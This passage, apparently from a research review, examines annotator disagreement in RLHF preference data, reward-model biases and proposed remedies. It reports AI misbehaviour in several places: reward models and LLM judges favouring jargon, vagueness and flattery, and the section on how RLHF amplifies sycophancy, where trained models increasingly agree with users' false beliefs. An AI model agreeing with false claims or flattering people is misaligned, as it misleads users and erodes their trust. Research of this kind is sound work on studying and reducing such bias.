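On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as confident about pairs that divided people (0.80) as about pairs on which they agreed (0.79). Majority labels make this likely, since they don't record how divided the vote was. The full set of labels does contain that information, so an ideal model trained on it would predict about 75% for a pair that splits people three to one and nearly 100% for a unanimous pair. But using all labels lowered the model's confidence on both kinds of pairs without separating them.

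The model seems to have learned how often annotators disagree in general but not which new pairs they will disagree on. Disagreement is difficult to predict from the text because responses that differ sharply in length or style can produce either agreement or strong preferences on both sides. The model was less confident when people rated the responses as tied, so it could identify some pairs on which most people had no preference.

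The results for HelpSteer2 are less clear. Confidence was about 0.03 to 0.04 lower on diverging pairs than on agreed ones. Models trained to predict ratings showed a larger difference. With majority labels, the average gap between their predicted ratings for two responses was 0.81 points when people agreed and 0.71 when they diverged. But the gap was 0.83 when people had significant preferences on both sides, so even these models were confident about the most divisive pairs.

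Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score gap could identify pairs with significant preferences on both sides. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen target above a randomly chosen non-target. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the reward models that gave each response a single score reached only 0.44 to 0.49. This is probably partly because the gaps were smallest for ties, which makes a small gap a better sign of indifference than of conflict. A developer who treats a large gap as proof of broad agreement could therefore train a language model to side confidently with one group.

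### How training magnifies a small bias

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models rely too much on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature while trying to keep the rest the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses. Four reward models trained on the same public data collection disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness.

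The training data contained only a slight preference for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one had a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

Even when a reward model fits the preference data accurately, selecting the highest-scoring response can turn a small preference into a large one. If people choose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when two responses are otherwise equal, the model will score it only 0.18 higher. But selecting by score will then choose it every time.

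The reward models' behaviour is harder to interpret because Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often a model preferred the exaggerated response, not by how much. Some of the apparent overreliance may come from counting a small difference in score as a definite preference. This cannot explain all of it, since people on average slightly disliked the exaggerated features and the models favoured them. The evidence that the training data caused the overreliance is also correlational, so the models may have acquired some of their preferences before they were trained on any preference labels.

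The reward models did not exaggerate every feature. Their preference for lists matched people's fairly closely, with disagreement in only about 15% of cases, and they favoured flattering responses about as often as people did. The LLM annotators tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose flattering responses roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Reinforcement learning can magnify a bias further. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this happens when a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. If training reaches the best possible result under the objective with penalty $\beta$, the probability of each response becomes

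$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose annotators prefer a response that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 55% of the time, which gives agreement an extra 0.2 points of reward. If the responses otherwise score equally, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time will agree more often after training, by an amount that depends on $\beta$.

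| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

With a weak penalty, a model trained on a 55% preference agrees with the false belief 93% of the time. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar effect. In this example, it picks an agreeing response whenever at least one of the $n$ candidates agrees, which happens 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% with 16. This rate would grow more slowly in practice because responses also differ in other qualities that affect their scores.

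The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If that model agreed with the false belief only 0.1% of the time, the same bias with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the rate to 0.7%. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that the change is small when the starting model almost always behaves the same way.

Annotators can also favour agreement in most comparisons without giving it a higher average score. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine tenths of pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, perhaps because agreeing would endorse a dangerous claim. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average score is 0.09 points lower because a 1% win rate implies a very large gap in score. Weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement, but strong optimisation could increase it because it depends more on the few highest-scoring responses.

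Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they applied best-of-$n$, agreement became more common on these questions as $n$ grew and less common on the rest.

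The score gap therefore predicted the direction of the change, even though the researchers had measured it on responses from a different model. But correction had the higher average score on most questions, so optimisation does not always encourage sycophancy. The overall effect depends on the size of the change on each group of questions. The researchers report one comparison with a model trained by reinforcement learning, and that model was more sycophantic than its starting version.

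These experiments connect reward scores to behaviour but do not show that annotators' biases created the scores. The evidence for that link is a proof about a reward model with unlimited labels and the correlation that Sharma and colleagues found between agreement and human preference. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when users label responses to their own prompts, because these users are more likely to share the false belief. A developer could test this by having the original users and independent annotators label the same responses, then training a separate reward model on each set of labels.

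## Which remedies have been shown to work?

Few remedies have been fairly tested on real disagreement between people, and most of the measured gains are small. Recording how strongly annotators prefer a response takes little extra effort and has helped in two studies. Newer reward models can identify some of the response pairs that people disagree on, and a small set of trusted labels can correct part of a language model's bias. Rules for balancing one group's preferences against another's have the weakest evidence, because researchers have mostly tested them on simulated disagreements.

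### More pairs or more labels per pair?

A developer who can afford 30,000 labels, each with a 25% chance of being a random error, could label 30,000 pairs once, or label 10,000 pairs three times and take the majority. An error rate of $e$ multiplies the number of labels needed to measure a slight preference by about $1/(1-2e)^2$, so $N$ labels are roughly as informative as $N(1-2e)^2$ labels without errors.

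| Labels per pair | Pairs | Correct after majority vote | Worth in error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 75% | 7,500 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 84% | 4,700 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 90% | 3,800 |

For training, labelling each pair once is the best use of this budget, even though a quarter of the labels are wrong. Majority voting produces cleaner labels but loses information, because a two-to-one vote and a unanimous vote give the same result. Collecting three labels per pair is worthwhile only if preparing a new pair costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a single label, as it might when an expert has to write each prompt.

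This calculation treats each label as a random draw from the population whose preferences matter. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this as a common and often unconscious assumption behind reward models. The assumption fails if one person labels all the medical questions and another labels all the jokes. Collecting more labels also doesn't correct errors that annotators share.

One label per pair cannot show where people disagree, and three are not much better. If the population is evenly split on a pair, three annotators will be unanimous a quarter of the time, and ten will be unanimous only 0.2% of the time. A developer who wants both training data and a measure of disagreement could label 25,000 pairs once and another 500 pairs ten times, for a total of 30,000 labels.

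### Better questions and instructions

Recording how strongly an annotator prefers one response over another takes little extra work, since the annotator has already read both. Using these strength ratings improved the Bradley-Terry reward model in the *HelpSteer2-Preference* experiments.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues found a similar benefit from finer rating scales. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained seven models on these ratings with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' outputs. The toxicity score fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a two-point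 scale.

All three versions used the same participants' answers, which the researchers had merged into fewer categories. That makes the comparison fairer than one between different groups of people. But the two-point version left out neutral answers, so it also had less data.

Clearer guidelines probably help too, although few studies isolate their effect. HelpSteer2, for instance, clarified its guidelines but also removed annotators and outlying labels. Written justifications give a reviewer something to check, but they take annotators time to write, and people can justify choices they never made, as Wu's swaps showed. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items, which measures inconsistency but doesn't reduce it.

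### Training annotators to answer as the model assumes

Developers usually try to make the reward model fit people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people's answers fit the model. Their participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple game, in which each move subtracted one point, collecting a coin added one and reaching the destination added 50.

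People can judge such a path by the points it collects or by the quality of its decisions, and the two can conflict. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a poor bet even if the ticket wins. If a reward model assumes that people are judging outcomes when they are judging decisions, it will learn the wrong reward from their feedback.

The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one standard. Showing people the relevant number beside each path (about 40 people per group) and teaching them to calculate it themselves (ten per group) both brought their answers closer to the standard. Changing only the question, for example to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", had a small effect that was statistically significant for the outcome standard but not for the decision standard (nine per group).

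People trained to judge outcomes did so more consistently, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed worse than those learned from untrained people's answers. When participants learned the decision standard in one game and then judged another, the training no longer had a clear effect on their answers, perhaps because the calculation had tired them. The results also apply only indirectly to chatbots because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, the different standards are largely the same when people judge a single response instead of a sequence of actions.

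The main objection to such training is that it changes the preferences it is supposed to help measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could make that distinction because they had taught every participant how the game awarded points. Condolence letters have no such scoring system, so a developer who trains annotators to judge them cannot tell whether the annotators now report their own tastes more accurately or have adopted the developer's. Teaching annotators what "slightly better" means on a form is less likely to change their preferences than teaching them which qualities to favour. A developer who wants particular qualities can say so in the guidelines, but the labels then measure compliance with those guidelines.

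### Reward models that predict disagreement

The simplest change to training is to keep every annotator's label. If a share $p$ of annotators choose response A, the average loss for a score gap $\Delta$ is

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest when $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The ideal gap is 2.2 if nine in ten annotators choose A, 1.1 if three in four do, and zero if they split evenly. Keeping every label therefore scales the gap to the level of agreement without any special loss function.

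The reward model has to predict that level from the text of new pairs, and it mostly failed to do so in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Keeping all labels also did not improve the model's predictions of individual annotators' choices. Accuracy was 64.8% with all labels and 66.3% with majority labels on MultiPref, and 67.8% and 68.3%, respectively, on HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict two numbers for each response, an average reward $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ that represents how much people's opinions vary. The difference between two rewards then follows a bell curve:

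$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big).$$

The correlation $\rho$ is higher when more annotators called the pair a tie, because people tend to give similar responses similar scores. The model uses $\rho$ only in training.

The next step is to divide the curve into ranges, one for each answer an annotator can give. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference for A, with the same cut-offs on B's side. If A's average reward is 0.5 higher than B's and $\rho$ is zero, the predicted answers depend heavily on the spread.

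| Spread of each reward | A significantly | A slightly | Tie | B slightly | B significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 42% | 42% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 18% | 18% | 15% | 17% |

A single-score model would treat these two pairs identically. Training adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ until the predicted shares are close to the annotators' actual answers. To find divisive pairs, the developer then calculates

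$$|\mu_A-\mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$$

and flags the lowest values, choosing $\lambda$ on separate data. With $\lambda = 1$, the first pair in the table gets −0.5 and the second gets −2.5.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings of a response. The model flags responses that are likely to get a 1 or a 5. The table shows how well each method predicted annotators' choices and how well it found pairs with significant preferences on both sides. The second measure is AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

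| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread, earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

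The best method on each dataset improved AUROC by about 0.16 over a single score, with little or no loss of accuracy. That comparison overstates the benefit of the new methods, because the single-score models did worse than chance. Flagging the pairs with the largest score gaps instead of the smallest would have given those models an AUROC of up to 0.56 on MultiPref and 0.52 on HelpSteer2. The gains over those figures are about 0.05 and 0.13, and the margin of error on each AUROC is around 0.07 because each test set has only about 70 divisive pairs.

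An AUROC of 0.648 is useful for deciding where to collect more labels, but it is too low for removing every divisive pair. Suppose the model's scores for divisive pairs and for all other pairs follow bell curves of equal width. A developer who sent the highest-scoring fifth of HelpSteer2 pairs to more annotators would then find about a third of the divisive pairs, and roughly four in five of the pairs sent would not be divisive.

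*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also predicts a distribution of ratings, but learns it from ordinary chosen-and-rejected pairs. The chance that the chosen response wins is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s} p_c(s)\,P(s_r < s),$$

where $p_c(s)$ is the probability that the chosen response gets rating $s$, and $s_r$ is the rejected response's rating. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models and argues that a distribution with two peaks can represent divided opinion. A single label per pair gives the model little reason to learn two peaks, however. The paper's own analysis shows that training pushes the chosen response towards the highest rating and the rejected one towards the lowest. Its benchmark gains are evidence of better ranking, not of better estimates of disagreement.

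### Allowing for wrong labels

Some losses assume that a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels are reversed at random. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* uses one of these. If $\ell_+$ is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and $\ell_-$ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell_+ - \epsilon\,\ell_-}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the recorded label's loss gets a weight of 4/3 and the opposite label's loss gets −1/3. The errors cancel over many labels because the average weight is $0.8 \times \tfrac{4}{3} - 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$ for the true label's loss and zero for the false label's loss.

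This works only if the developer knows the error rate, and estimates for Anthropic's data range from about 10% to almost 40%. It also treats a sincere minority opinion as an error. Because the loss has no lower limit, a large model that memorises individual labels can keep reducing it by widening the score gaps. Christiano and colleagues' cap on predicted probabilities avoids this problem.

The same paper also proposes giving uncertain labels less weight. A small language model, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, learns from 30% of the human labels and then labels the remaining pairs. A larger model trains on those labels, each weighted by

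$$C = 2\,\sigma(\text{score gap}) - 1.$$

A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. On Anthropic's data, the larger model did better than one trained with ordinary DPO on the full set of human labels, even when the small model had learned from only 20% of those labels.

This could greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but each experiment ran only once, and "better" results were those that scored higher on a reward model, which is another model trained on preferences. The weights could also favour majority tastes, since a single-score model can make confident predictions about pairs that people disagree on.

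### Combining people and language models

A developer with a limited budget can have a language model label most pairs and have people label the ones the model is likely to get wrong. This worked for fact-checking in Jain and colleagues' study, but each sentence there was either accurate or not. For preferences, the closest evidence is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which measured how often different labelling methods reproduced the labels in a human-verified dataset.

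| Method | Uncontroversial pairs | Potentially controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language model with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

Human guidance helped the language model most on controversial pairs. The comparison may favour the combined methods, though, if the original labellers used similar tools. Matching the original labels also does not show that a method represents everyone who would disagree with them.

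A developer can have people label a random sample of pairs and use their labels to estimate the language model's bias. Suppose a language model prefers the longer response in 72% of 10,000 pairs. On a separate sample of 500 pairs, the model prefers the longer response 70% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time. The model overstates the preference by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 62%.

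Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. With $N$ pairs labelled only by the language model and $n$ labelled by people as well, their corrected loss is

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j)-\ell_j(z_j)\big].$$

Here $\hat z$ is the language model's label, $z$ is the human label and $\ell$ is the DPO loss. The term in brackets measures how much the loss changes when the language model's label replaces the human one. The weight $w_j$ is larger for human-labelled pairs that resemble the pairs in the larger set, which matters when different models generated the two sets of responses.

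Removing bias can add noise. In the example, the 500 human labels alone would estimate the preference for longer responses with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the language model agrees with people on 85% of pairs, the correction reduces this to 1.7 points. If it agrees on only 63%, the standard error rises to 2.7 points, and the developer would do better to use the human labels alone. The correction breaks even at about 75% agreement, roughly the top of the range Casu and colleagues found for open-ended chat. Using the language model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts could reduce the noise.

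Xia and colleagues tested the method with deliberately biased judges, which agreed with the trusted labels only 63% to 67% of the time. In each task, 20% of the pairs had trusted labels. The table shows the trained models' win rates against reference responses, alongside those of models trained entirely on trusted labels.

| Task and evaluator | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | All trusted labels |
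|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction closed about 30% to 55% of the gap in every row, although the dialogue gains are within the margin of error. Claude Haiku supplied the trusted labels for summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment model supplied them for the reviews. The experiments therefore show that a few labels from one model can correct another model's known bias, but they do not test the method on human labels, which are noisier and reflect many people's tastes.

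The experiments also lack a model trained on the trusted 20% alone, so it is unclear how much the other 80% contributed. Results from a variant of the method suggest that much of the improvement came from the trusted labels. For summaries, with Claude Haiku as the evaluator, the correction raised this variant's win rate from 65.6% to 69.8%, and adding a term based only on trusted labels raised it to 75.8%. The extra term also weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may explain part of the second increase.

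### Whose preferences should win?

When people want different things, the developer needs a rule for combining their preferences. Suppose 70% of users rate a detailed answer 9, a medium one 6 and a brief one 2, while the other 30% rate the same answers 2, 6 and 9.

| Rule | Answer chosen | Rating by the 70% | Rating by the 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Detailed | 9 | 2 |
| Borda count | Detailed | 9 | 2 |
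| Highest average rating | Detailed | 9 | 2 |
| MaxMin | Medium | 6 | 6 |
| Personal reward models | One for each group | 9 | 9 |

Chua and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF as a group-aware alternative to a single reward. It trains the language model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In this example, the smaller group gains four points and the larger group loses three. The rule would choose the same answer even if the smaller group were only 1% of users, and people would disagree about whether that is fair.

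MaxMin also needs a common scale for the groups' rewards, and pairwise choices do not provide one. Adding 5 to each of the smaller group's scores would not change its predicted choices, but it would make MaxMin choose the detailed answer. The developer has to set the scale some other way, for example with ratings, and then assume that a rating of 6 means the same to both groups.

Personal reward models avoid the compromise, but they need data about each person. He et al. found that some people are much harder to imitate than others. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) instead estimates how opinion is distributed by combining predictions from simulated personas based on demographic statistics. This needs less data from individuals, but it depends on how accurately a model represents the people it simulates.

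The evidence for personalised reward models and alternatives such as MaxMin-RLHF is thin. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on these methods relied on simulated disagreement, in which the researchers decided what people would disagree about and how often. Such tests can show that a method finds groups the researchers created, but real annotators may not fall into clear groups.

Even a majority vote can depend on how ties are broken. In Chua and colleagues' study, picking the response with the most acceptances for each prompt gave response A 57 wins, B 36 and C 14, although B had more acceptances in total than A. Ties are common with only three judges per prompt, and these counts look like the result of breaking ties in alphabetical order. If every response had been equally acceptable, that rule would have given A about 56 wins, B 31 and C 19.

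Ali and colleagues used real ratings to compare five ways of handling disagreement. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows the maximum number of toxicity labels each method could have kept.

| Method | Change in toxicity score | Maximum number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
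| Use only the first person's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 | About 260 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging, which hides disagreement as thoroughly as majority voting, did almost as well. The two best methods both use everyone's rating. Majority voting is a poor fit for a five-point scale, because three people may give three different answers. Unanimous ratings could have produced a weak result because there were so few of them.

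They also trained separate models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. These differences are smaller than the gap between averaging and majority voting.

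The choice of annotators therefore affected the models, but the scores do not show which group's model was better. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its ratings of emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' judgments than to others'. Asking members of each group to judge the models would be a better test. People within a group also disagreed widely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity, so a separate reward model for each group would still miss most of the disagreement.

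The paper also describes the groups' own ratings in a way that is easy to misread. It reports that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure comes from an odds ratio. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving a rating above some level, a man's chance would be about 45%.

### Rubrics and checkable answers

A rubric replaces "Which response is better?" with narrower questions, such as whether a response answers every part of the request. People can agree well on such questions, as they did about specific rules in *EUDAIMONIA*. But the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study applied different standards even with a detailed rubric.

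Small disagreements also add up. If two people agree on each of five yes-or-no criteria 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all five only 59% of the time. Their total scores will match more often than that, because some disagreements cancel out.

The developer must still decide how much each criterion counts. For responses that Ali and colleagues' participants rated as emotionally aware, they also judged the response toxic in 20.8% of ratings. A rubric with both criteria would record this conflict, which a single preference label hides, but could not resolve it. Two developers could train very different models from the same rubric answers by weighting the criteria differently.

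Automatic checks can replace annotators when a task has a correct answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. They are easy to repeat and a confident tone doesn't affect them, but they catch only the errors they test for, so a faulty program can still pass, as some did in Wen and colleagues' study. A program can check a condolence letter's length and the names in it, but not whether the words are comforting. Developers can automate what a program can check and save annotators' time for the other judgments, where disagreements are more likely to reflect what different readers want.
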